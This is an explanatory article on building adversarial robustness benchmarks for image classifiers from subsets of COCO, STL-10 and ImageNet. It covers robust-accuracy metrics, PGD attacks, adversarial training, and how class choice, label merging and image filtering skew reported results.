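# Adversarial robustness benchmarks built from subsets of COCO, STL-10 and ImageNet

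## What the three datasets contain and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, and the alterations that fool it can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct under such alterations. A robustness benchmark measures it with a set of test images, an attack, and a limit on how much the attack may change each image. Researchers often take the images from a few classes of a larger public dataset, commonly COCO, STL-10 or ImageNet.

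How researchers prepare the images can greatly change measured robustness. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, trained one classifier on ordinary crops of ten COCO object classes and another on the same crops with everything except the object blacked out. Under attack, the first labelled 30.80% of the test images correctly and the second 53.62%. Blacking out the background also took those pixels away from the attacker, so the gap does not by itself show that backgrounds make classifiers fragile. The object outlines came from human annotators, whom a deployed system would not have. Working out how much each change contributed to the gain requires knowing what the images contain and exactly what the percentage counts.

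### The source collections

COCO (Common Objects in Context) contains 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues, in *Microsoft COCO*, searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" to get cluttered pictures with several other objects in them, because a web search tends to return pictures of one centred object. The average COCO image contains 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 3.0 for ImageNet by their count. COCO's 91 categories are everyday nouns like "dog" or "chair", and the released annotation files cover 80 of them.

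COCO's object outlines make it useful for separating objects from their backgrounds. Paid workers traced some 2.5 million objects individually. The tracing alone took over 22 worker hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 55,000 hours in total. A single worker drew each outline, after passing a training task that only about one worker in three passed. Three to five others then judged the outline and sent it back if it was poor. A street scene with a car, a dog and four people has no single correct label for classification, so a benchmark builder has to turn such scenes into pictures of one thing.

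STL-10 needs no such changes. *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset* (Coates, Lee and Ng) describes ten classes (airplane, bird, car, cat, deer, dog, horse, monkey, ship, truck) of 96×96-pixel colour images, with 500 training and 800 test images per class. The dataset also has 100,000 unlabelled images, because it was made for research on learning from unlabelled data. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011), which introduced the dataset, reports 51.5% accuracy using images shrunk to 32×32 pixels and only 100 labelled training images per class. Stanford's files contain pixels, labels and indices for splitting the training data, but no object outlines. The labelled images came from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

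ImageNet itself is far larger, with more than 14 million labelled images in about 22,000 categories, according to Lin and colleagues. In classification papers, "ImageNet" nearly always refers to a subset of 1,000 classes, in which each photograph has one label and usually shows one main object. The categories come from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy, and mix everyday nouns with fine distinctions such as breeds of dog. Most of the images have no object outlines. Vaishnavi and colleagues give this as their reason for using COCO, and they make the same complaint about CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes used in much robustness research.

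### Three ways to count the same attack

Suppose a classifier faces ten test images, first as they are and then after an attack.

| Images | Unmodified | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | correct | correct |
| 6–8 | correct | wrong |
| 9–10 | wrong | wrong |

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly labeled images that the classifier mislabels after the attack, here 3 of 8, or 37.5%. It equals one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, or 1 − 0.50/0.80.

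That shortcut works only if every image misclassified before the attack stays misclassified after it. Suppose the attack happens to change the prediction for image 10 to the correct label. A script that counts correct labels after the attack then finds six, and the shortcut gives 25%, although the attack has still flipped three of the eight images that were classified correctly before it. The formal definition avoids this problem. *RobustBench*, a standardised benchmark from 2021 by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. The allowed changes include no change at all, so image 10 still fails.

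Papers also use different denominators for the attack success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of initially correct images, as above. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by the number of all images, which changes the rate from 37.5% to 30%, or to 50% if the two clean errors count as successful attacks. As *RobustBlack* (2024) notes, the success rate equals 1 minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%. Clean accuracy is seldom that high on a small subset of hard photographs.

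Suppose another classifier gets six of the ten images right before the attack and five after it. Its robust accuracy is also 50%, but the attack success rate is 1 in 6, about 17%. The two classifiers would be equally accurate under constant attack, even though the attack does very different amounts of damage to them. Readers can compare classifiers in both ways if a paper reports clean and robust accuracy, but not if it reports only a success rate.

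### The budget and the attacker

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually measure it with either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. Under ℓ∞, each red, green and blue value in the image may change by up to ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and are usually rescaled to the range 0 to 1, which is why budgets are written as fractions such as 8/255. Under ℓ2, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. With ε = 0.5, one value could change by half its full range if the rest stayed the same.

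Croce and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, which pixels they may change and by how much. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. Grey-box is a loose term for partial knowledge. For example, if a separate model first finds and outlines the object, a grey-box attacker might have the classifier's weights but not that model's.

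How much an attacker knows about the model can by itself change robust accuracy by many percentage points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that its CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks tested and 64% against black-box attacks.

### How the standard attack works

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For an image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

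maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The permitted images x + δ form what mathematicians call a ball of radius ε around x, though under ℓ∞ it is really a cube. Nobody can search it exhaustively. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches it by repeated small steps, and in the ℓ∞ case it goes as follows:

1. Start at the original image or, better, at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
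3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of its allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))], where Π is the projection. Vaishnavi and colleagues used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With those settings, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It may later decrease, because changes to the other pixels also change the gradient. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε.

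If PGD finds a misclassified image, the classifier has certainly failed on it, but if PGD finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which is intractable to compute for networks of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

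The conjecture offers little assurance when a defence makes gradients uninformative. Croce and colleagues describe a defence published in 2020 by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD, lowered this to 18.50%. Running one of the four, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. All three figures are for the same network and budget.

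*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends an easy check on the attack, which is to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget ε until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy must eventually reach zero because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. A curve that levels off above zero suggests that the attack is faulty. Researchers don't always follow this advice, and according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), standard evaluations still report robust accuracy at one fixed budget.

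### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is the attack from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, PGD attacks each batch of images using the model's current weights, and an optimiser then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly before the next batch.

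Vaishnavi and colleagues found that adversarial training on COCO crops with intact backgrounds raised robust accuracy from 2.28% to 30.80% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.46% to 61.51%. Croce and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in clean accuracy in every highly robust CIFAR-10 model they collected.

### Why researchers cut subsets

Adversarial training also takes much more computing time than ordinary training. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, used subsets of all three collections: six COCO classes at 32×32 pixels, STL-10 at 96×96, and ten ImageNet classes at 224×224. On the ImageNet subset, they adversarially trained a network for 20 passes through 5,000 images, with 50 PGD steps per image in each pass. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward run through the network, as does the training update after the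 50 steps. That makes 51 pairs of runs per image per pass, or 5.1 million pairs in total, compared with 100,000 for ordinary training. With a thousand classes of 500 images each, the total would be 510 million for one classifier at one perturbation budget.

Testing also requires a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues used 100 steps for their ℓ2 attacks at test time, which on all 8,000 STL-10 test images would mean 800,000 steps for each point on a curve. They tested on 100 images instead, so each image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. The computation required probably also explains why the RobustBench leaderboards of 2021 had 63 ℓ∞ entries for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet, though the paper does not give this reason.

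A foreground mask marks which pixels in an image count as the object and which as background. Any experiment that treats the two differently needs a mask for every image. COCO's object outlines provide masks, but only for COCO's own categories. For STL-10 and ImageNet, Tong and colleagues had to compute masks with DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look in a picture.

Anyone who builds such a subset then has a series of decisions to make, and the ten-class COCO set of Vaishnavi and colleagues shows one answer to each:

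1. Which classes to keep, and whether to merge any. They dropped "person" as too frequent and kept the ten most frequent of the rest.
2. Which images to use, and how to get one object per picture. They cropped a square around the object and blacked out any others that overlapped it.
3. What resolution and budget to set. They chose 32×32 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
4. Where the masks come from and what fills the background. They used COCO's own outlines and filled with black.
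5. What the attacker may change. For the classifier trained on ordinary crops it was the whole picture, and for the one trained on masked crops only the object.

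## Choosing classes and merging labels

The class list determines which test images are included and which wrong labels an attacker can aim for. With the same network and attack, the choice of images alone can change robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Some classes are much easier to attack

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, broke robust accuracy down by class. One of their networks, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1% under a PGD attack. The classes behind that average look very different from one another:

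| Class | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% |
| Truck | 66.8% |
| Airplane | 63.8% |
| Ship | 63.1% |
| Horse | 59.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% |
| Bird | 39.1% |
| Dog | 38.6% |
| Deer | 36.7% |
| Cat | 25.3% |

The four vehicle classes average 66.3% and the six animal classes 42.8%. Testing this network only on vehicle images would give a result 23.5 points higher than testing it only on animal images, even if the network could still choose any of the ten classes in both tests.

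STL-10 has nine of these ten classes, with monkeys in place of frogs, and it shows the same unevenness. Tian and colleagues report that the gap between the most and least robust class reached 40 to 50 points on STL-10, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. It reached 80 points among the 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes they plotted. Having equal numbers of images per class doesn't prevent these gaps, and neither does similar performance across classes on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst class was about five times as large with adversarial training as with ordinary training.

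The ranking also stays fairly stable. Tian and colleagues tried four ways of training a robust network against five attacks, and in all 20 combinations automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the images and labels, whatever the defence. A stronger attack also lowers accuracy more on hard classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced a single-step attack with PGD on the network in the table, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 71.6% on automobiles and from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats. A weak attack will therefore overstate robustness more on a subset of hard classes than on a subset of easy ones.

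Most errors are between similar classes. In another of their tests, a robust network labelled 710 of 1,000 cat pictures correctly before an attack and 262 after it. Of the 738 attacked cats it misclassified, it labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, but only 97 as vehicles. On STL-10, attacks caused almost no dogs to be labelled as trucks. Cat is therefore a hard class mainly because the benchmark also includes dogs, frogs and deer. This raises the question of what happens when a builder removes those classes.

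### Why removing wrong answers cannot hurt a fixed network

A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest one. Let zₖ(x) be the logit of class k for image x, let y be the true class, and let S be the list of permitted answers. The margin is the true logit minus the largest wrong one:

m_S(x) = z_y(x) − max { zₖ(x) : k in S, k ≠ y }.

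The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Now delete some wrong classes from S, which leaves a shorter list S′ that still contains y. The true logit stays where it was. The maximum runs over fewer numbers, so it either stays the same or drops. Therefore

m_S′(x) ≥ m_S(x) for every image x, attacked or not.

An image x is robust if the margin m_S(x + δ) is above zero for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Shortening the class list cannot lower the margin for any δ, so every image that was robust with the long list is also robust with the short one, and robust accuracy on those images cannot fall. Setting δ = 0 gives the same result for clean accuracy.

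Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck. The margin is 4 − 5 = −1, and the classifier answers "dog". If "dog" is removed from the class list, the margin becomes 4 − 1 = 3 and the classifier answers correctly. But the attacker was aiming for "dog", and one who knew that "truck" was the only wrong class left would change the image differently and might succeed within the same perturbation budget. A benchmark builder who shortens the list therefore has to rerun the attack, because rescoring the old attacked images will usually overestimate robust accuracy.

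The guarantee does not cover the attack success rate. For example, if a network labels five of ten clean images correctly and still labels those five correctly after the attack, the success rate is zero. Deleting a class might let the network label three more clean images correctly, all of which it mislabels after the attack. Robust accuracy would still be 50%, but the success rate would rise to 3 in 8, or 37.5%.

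The guarantee also requires the same test images, but dropping a class normally removes its images along with its label. Removing the automobile images from the CIFAR-10 test above would lower the average from 52.2% to 50.0% over the remaining nine classes. Removing "automobile" from the possible answers might recover some of that loss, for instance on trucks, but not necessarily all of it.

### What retraining changes

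Most benchmark builders train a new network on the shortened class list. Its logits come from different weights, so the inequality above no longer applies to the two networks.

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of removing a class on CIFAR-10. They started with 200 cat pictures that an attack had caused a network to misclassify as dogs. After they removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network, the attack failed on 119 of the 200. It still succeeded on the other 81, so the dog class was not the only source of vulnerability. The experiment followed only pictures on which the attack had previously succeeded, so it doesn't show how many previously robust cat pictures became vulnerable after retraining.

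A network learns whatever separates its classes, so the training data alone can make it more or less robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of what networks learn consists of patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network used. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a robust accuracy of 21.85% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training on the originals, while clean accuracy fell from 95.25% to 85.40%.

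*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical model to show how large the effect can be. The model has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount η towards the label. One weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging enough of them gives more than 99% clean accuracy. An attacker who may change every value by 2η can turn each shift towards the label into an equal shift away from it, which reduces the accuracy of the averaging classifier to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without this attack. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training leads to the fragile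 solution and adversarial training to the robust one.

Changing the class list can change which features a network can use. A network separating cats from dogs needs details of the animals, whereas one separating cats from trucks may need only faint differences in colour or texture. If an attacker can easily reverse those differences, ordinary retraining on the easier list could lower robust accuracy on cats. Adversarial training works against this but does not restore the guarantee.

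*UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds and compares four class sets that differ in the share of object parts, such as beaks or wheels, common to more than one class. The paper tests its defence, UnMask, which identifies an object from its detected parts, against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the part detector. The table gives robust accuracy when the classifier is a ResNet-50 and the attack is a variant of PGD with momentum, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

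| Classes | Parts in common | UnMask | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9% | 82% | 22% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 77% | 2% |
| 5 | 23.5% | 79% | 25% |
| 5 | 29.4% | 73% | 12% |

UnMask was more accurate with five classes that shared 23.5% of their parts (79%) than with three classes that shared half of them (77%), although five classes offer more ways to be wrong. Freitas and colleagues conclude that overlap matters more than the number of classes. Comparisons between sets of the same size support this, because the set with less overlap gave UnMask higher accuracy in all eight attack settings they tried on this network. But the five-class set with 29.4% overlap scored below the three-class set with 50%, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Under ordinary PGD at 16/255, the three-class set with 50% overlap beat both five-class sets, with 68% against 66% and 61%. The four sets also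 contain different objects and different numbers of images, which could contribute to the differences in accuracy.

The last column matters more for benchmark builders. The adversarially trained network does not use a part detector, yet its robust accuracy ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the class set. UnMask's lead over it ranged from 54 to 75 points. Freitas and colleagues suggest that users could choose classes with few parts in common. That makes sense for a product whose designer can pick the categories, but on a benchmark it would raise the score without improving the defence.

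### Merging classes: Restricted ImageNet

A builder can also merge classes instead of dropping them. Tsipras and colleagues grouped similar ImageNet classes into superclasses and discarded the rest of the dataset, because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was too hard and took too much computation. They called the result Restricted ImageNet. The text of their paper mentions eight superclasses, but its table lists nine, and Ilyas and colleagues later published the same nine. The class numbers below follow the standard ordering of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, starting at 0. The validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has 50 images per class.

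| Superclass | ImageNet class numbers | Classes merged | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 5,900 |
| Bird | 80–100 | 21 | 1,050 |
| Insect | 300–319 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Primate | 365–382 | 18 | 900 |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 | 450 |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 | 250 |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 | 250 |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 | 200 |
| Frog | 30–32 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | | 203 | 10,150 |

Dogs make up 58% of the images, so a program that always answers "dog" has a clean accuracy of 58%. Under any attack and at any budget, its robust accuracy is also 58% and the attack success rate is zero, because changing the picture doesn't change the answer. Averaging the accuracies of the nine superclasses instead gives 11%, because the program gets one class entirely right and the other eight entirely wrong.

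Published results on Restricted ImageNet fall on both sides of 58%, the accuracy of always answering "dog". *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports robust accuracy between 38.67% and 56.64% for four adversarially trained networks, tested on a random sample of the set at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Always answering "dog" would have beaten all four if the sample contained the usual share of dogs and every image counted equally. The networks can recognise other animals, since their clean accuracy was between 80% and 87%, but 56.64% looks much less impressive next to 58%. A paper that reports plain accuracy on this set should also give the 58% baseline.

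*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on heavily edited images, for example with patterns or icons laid over them. The edits are so strong that people could no longer tell one breed of dog from another, so the researchers merged 207 ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses. Of the original classes, 109 are dogs and 49 are birds. A classifier that got every dog right and everything else wrong would have an overall accuracy of almost 53%, and one that also got every bird right would exceed 76%. The researchers therefore compute accuracy for each superclass and average the results.

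That average depends more on luck with a few images. Three of the 16 superclasses, including "cleaver" and "rotisserie", each consist of a single ImageNet class with 50 validation images, so one picture of a cleaver affects the result as much as 109 pictures of dogs. In Restricted ImageNet, one picture of a frog would count as much as 39 pictures of dogs. Reporting the accuracy of each superclass avoids having to choose an average, and needs only a small table for nine or 16 superclasses.

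### Scoring a merged class

A builder can train a network with one output per superclass, or take an existing network with 1,000 outputs and convert its answers at test time. Stimberg and colleagues chose conversion because it let them test published ImageNet networks as they were. Conversion needs a rule for turning many scores into one, and the obvious candidates can disagree about the same picture:

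- Top class: find the single highest-scoring original class and answer with its superclass.
- Summed probabilities: add up the probabilities of all classes in each superclass and pick the largest total.
- Averaged probabilities: divide each of those totals by the number of classes in the superclass, then pick the largest.
- Averaged logits: average the raw scores before turning them into probabilities.

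Suppose a network gives the 118 dog classes a combined probability of 90% and the five cat classes a combined 10%. Summing gives "dog". Averaging gives "cat", because each dog class averages 0.90/118, or 0.76%, and each cat class 0.10/5, or 2%. With these two superclasses, averaging gives "dog" only if the dog classes have more than 118/123 of the probability, about 96%. The top-class rule depends on how the probability is spread within each superclass. If a single breed has 60%, the answer is "dog", but if every breed has 0.76% and one kind of cat has 6%, it is "cat".

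Averaging looks absurd in this example, but there is a good argument for it. ImageNet has roughly as many training pictures of each breed of dog as of each kind of cat. A network trained on them learns that 118 classes' worth of pictures are dogs and only five classes' worth are cats, and this head start is built into its probabilities. By Bayes' rule, when all original classes are equally common, the probability P(k | x) of class k given image x is proportional to P(x | k), the probability of such an image within that class. Averaging over the dog classes gives

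(1/118) Σ P(k | x) ∝ (1/118) Σ P(x | k) = P(x | dog),

which measures how typical the picture is of dogs in general, without the head start. This is the right quantity to compare if all superclasses are equally common. If 58% of the test pictures really are dogs, the head start is useful information and summing is better. Averaged probabilities therefore go with accuracy averaged by superclass, which is how Stimberg and colleagues combine them, and summed probabilities go with plain accuracy. The argument assumes that the network's probabilities are well calibrated, and an attack sets out to make them wrong.

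Averaging logits has no such justification. A logit is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a probability, so averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean, which low scores pull down. For example, a network might give "beagle" a logit of 12, the other 117 dog classes 0, and all five cat classes 1. Among these classes, "beagle" has a probability of 99.9%. But the average dog logit is 12/118, or about 0.1, and the average cat logit is 1, so the resulting label is "cat". Real networks tend to raise the scores of all dog breeds when shown a dog, so mistakes this extreme are probably rare. The networks that Chen and colleagues scored with averaged logits still labelled at least 80% of clean pictures correctly.

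Merging labels under the top-class rule can never lower the robust accuracy of a fixed network on fixed images, because a network that gives the correct original class under every permitted change also gives the correct superclass under each of them. Merging labels with either kind of averaging can lower it, as the beagle example shows.

The attack should raise a loss computed from the superclass scores, using the same rule that determines the final prediction. An attack that raises the ordinary loss on the 1,000 original classes may only change the prediction from beagle to basset hound. That is not an error when both breeds are merged into one class, so the measured robust accuracy can come out too high.

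Chen and colleagues used different rules for different models in the same comparison. They averaged logits for the adversarially trained networks, but for their own classifier they used only the logit of the first class in each superclass. Their classifier is a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by removing noise. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once for each candidate label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. They may have used one class per superclass because running the model for every class is slow. Their model reached a robust accuracy of 58.40%, compared with 56.64% for the best of the others, and they note that it did better despite this restriction.

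They treat the single class as a handicap, which it partly is. The first dog class is the Chihuahua, so the model has to find a Saint Bernard more like a Chihuahua than like a tabby cat or a black grouse. But each wrong superclass is also represented by only one class. This leaves eight wrong classes instead of 85 for a picture of a dog, and removing wrong classes from a fixed model can only help it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. The lead of 1.76 points corresponds to four or five pictures in a sample of 256, so a change of scoring rule could plausibly reverse it. Scoring every model under both rules, with a new attack for each, would show whether it does.

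### One name, several lists

Names such as "ImageNet-10" and "ImageNet-100" give the number of classes but not which ones, and researchers have used the same name for different lists. Some draw the hundred classes of an ImageNet-100 at random, while others take every tenth class in numerical order, which always yields 11 or 12 of the 118 dog classes. A random draw yields about 12 on average, but 6 or 18 would not be very surprising. Each additional breed adds a class that is easily confused with the other breeds.

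Ten-class subsets of ImageNet can differ even more. The teaching organisation fast.ai publishes Imagenette, which contains things that are easy to tell apart, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and Imagewoof, which contains ten kinds of dog. Attacks often swap similar classes, so robust accuracy is unlikely to be similar on the two subsets.

Superclass names can hide differences too. Both Restricted ImageNet and the benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues have a class named "bird":

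| Superclass | Restricted ImageNet | Stimberg and colleagues | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 21 classes | 49 classes | 17 classes |
| Dog | 118 classes | 109 classes | 109 classes |
| Cat | 5 classes | 6 classes | 5 classes |

The bird class in Restricted ImageNet includes grouse, parrots and toucans but not owls, flamingos or penguins, which Stimberg and colleagues do include. Their dog class leaves out nine breeds, including the Chihuahua and the dalmatian, and their cat class includes the cougar. The two benchmarks therefore measure robust accuracy for "bird" on largely different animals.

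Benchmarks with the same class list can still test robustness under different conditions. Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues used the same 203 classes under the same name, but the ℓ2 budget was 1 in the earlier paper and 3 in the later one. Both papers print their class numbers, so a reader can confirm that the classes match.

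## Selecting images and turning COCO scenes into single-object pictures

After choosing the classes, the benchmark builder has to find pictures of them. With STL-10 and ImageNet, this mostly means deciding which photographs to keep, but with COCO the builder must first turn crowded scenes into pictures of single objects. In both cases the discarded images are seldom a random sample, so discarding them changes the measured accuracy.

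### From COCO scenes to MS-COCO-IC

Vaishnavi and colleagues named their ten-class COCO set MS-COCO-IC. They built it in five steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical photograph of a person sitting on a chair at a dining table with a bottle on it.

1. They cut out a separate picture for each object, using COCO's boxes and outlines, and stored it with its mask and label. The photograph becomes a chair picture, a table picture, a bottle picture and a person picture. Each has one correct answer, but most of the room is gone.
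2. Where another object's box overlapped, they painted that object's pixels black. The chair picture now has a black hole in the shape of the sitter.
3. They adjusted each crop to a square. A bottle three times as tall as it is wide fills at most a third of a square that encloses it, so this step can add a lot of background. Across the dataset, about 56% of the pixels belong to the object.
4. They resized every crop to 32×32 pixels. Large objects lose detail, small ones become blurry enlargements, and a distant car ends up as big as a near one.
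5. They dropped the "person" class and kept the ten most frequent of the others.

The result has 100,000 training crops and 51,271 test crops.

| Class | Training crops | Test crops | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 21,674 | 11,077 | 21.6% |
| Car | 18,498 | 9,594 | 18.7% |
| Book | 12,094 | 6,188 | 12.1% |
| Bottle | 10,923 | 5,735 | 11.2% |
| Dining table | 10,291 | 5,274 | 10.3% |
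| Umbrella | 6,510 | 3,309 | 6.5% |
| Boat | 5,531 | 2,797 | 5.5% |
| Motorcycle | 5,340 | 2,703 | 5.3% |
| Sheep | 4,748 | 2,432 | 4.7% |
| Cow | 4,391 | 2,162 | 4.2% |

There are five times as many chairs as cows. A program that always answers "chair" is right on 21.6% of the test crops under any attack. The adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy on ordinary crops is 30.80%, only about nine points higher.

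The black holes from step 2 remove a competing object but leave its silhouette, and a rider-shaped hole above a machine is a good clue that the machine is a motorcycle. People therefore still influence the results, although "person" is not one of the classes. Even the "ordinary" crops depend on human annotation, because a COCO worker had to trace the person in a chair before anyone could paint that person black, whereas a deployed classifier would get the image with the person still in it.

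Cropping can also produce several images from one photograph. These are not independent samples, so they should all go into the training set or all into the test set. Otherwise a network could be trained on one chair and tested on another from the same room in the same light. Vaishnavi and colleagues do not explain how they divided the photographs, but they probably kept COCO's own division, which would keep all crops from one photograph together. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports about 82,000 training and 40,000 validation photographs in COCO's 2014 release, a ratio of 2.05, and MS-COCO-IC has a similar ratio of 1.95 training crops for every test crop.

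### Segment-6

Segment-6, the COCO set that Tong and colleagues used, also consists of 32×32 crops with COCO's outlines as masks. Cong and Prakash, who helped create MS-COCO-IC, prepared Segment-6 in 2019, but the two sets have no class in common. Segment-6 contains trains, birds, cats, dogs, toilets and clocks, with 3,000 training and 200 test images of each.

Having equal numbers of images per class in Segment-6 lowers the score for always giving the same answer to 16.7% and makes plain accuracy equal to the average over classes. It also leaves fewer images. Segment-6 has 1,200 test images, about one for every 43 in MS-COCO-IC. Models are likely to confuse cats with dogs in Segment-6, and sheep with cows or chairs with the dining tables they stand around in MS-COCO-IC. Two papers that both report robust accuracy "on COCO at 32×32" may therefore have tested on entirely different objects.

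A benchmark with a fixed number of images per class also needs a rule for choosing them. A random draw keeps the original mix of large, small, clear and half-hidden objects. Choosing the 3,000 birds that appear largest would give an easier dataset, though either set could be described as "3,000 bird images".

### Filtering with a detector

Many builders let a model do the choosing. A detector is a network that finds objects in a picture and marks where they are. If a benchmark needs a mask for every image and the masks come from a detector, the simplest policy is to discard every image in which it finds nothing. Suppose this happens to 20 of 100 test images:

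| Detector | Images | Classifier right, clean | Classifier right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the object | 80 | 72 | 45 |
| Misses the object | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 47 |

The classifier is right on 90% of the images where the detector succeeds and 50% of those where it fails. Keeping only the images where the detector succeeds therefore raises clean accuracy from 82% to 90% (72 out of 80), even though the classifier is unchanged. Robust accuracy also rises, from 47% to 56%, and the attack success rate falls from 43% to 37.5%.

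The size of the gain follows from two numbers. Let p be the share of images that the builder keeps, a the accuracy on those images and b the accuracy on the rest. Accuracy before filtering is pa + (1 − p)b, and afterwards it is a. The difference is

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b),

that is, the share of images discarded times the accuracy gap between kept and discarded images. Here it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Filtering does no harm if the classifier does equally well on both groups, but this is unlikely. Blur, darkness and obstruction make life difficult for detectors and classifiers alike.

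Filtering can also reverse a comparison. For example, a defence that blacks out everything outside the detector's outline might be right on 76 of the 80 images where the detector succeeds, and give no answer on the other 20 because it has no outline. Its clean accuracy over all 100 images is 76%, below the plain classifier's 82%. On the filtered set, which leaves out the 20 images without an outline, it leads by 95% to 90%. A fairer test would count a missing outline as an error, or let the defence fall back on the unmasked image. If it used the plain classifier as the fallback, it would get ten more images right and reach 86%.

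Any filtering should use only the clean images, because discarding images on which the detector fails after the attack would remove some successful attacks from the count.

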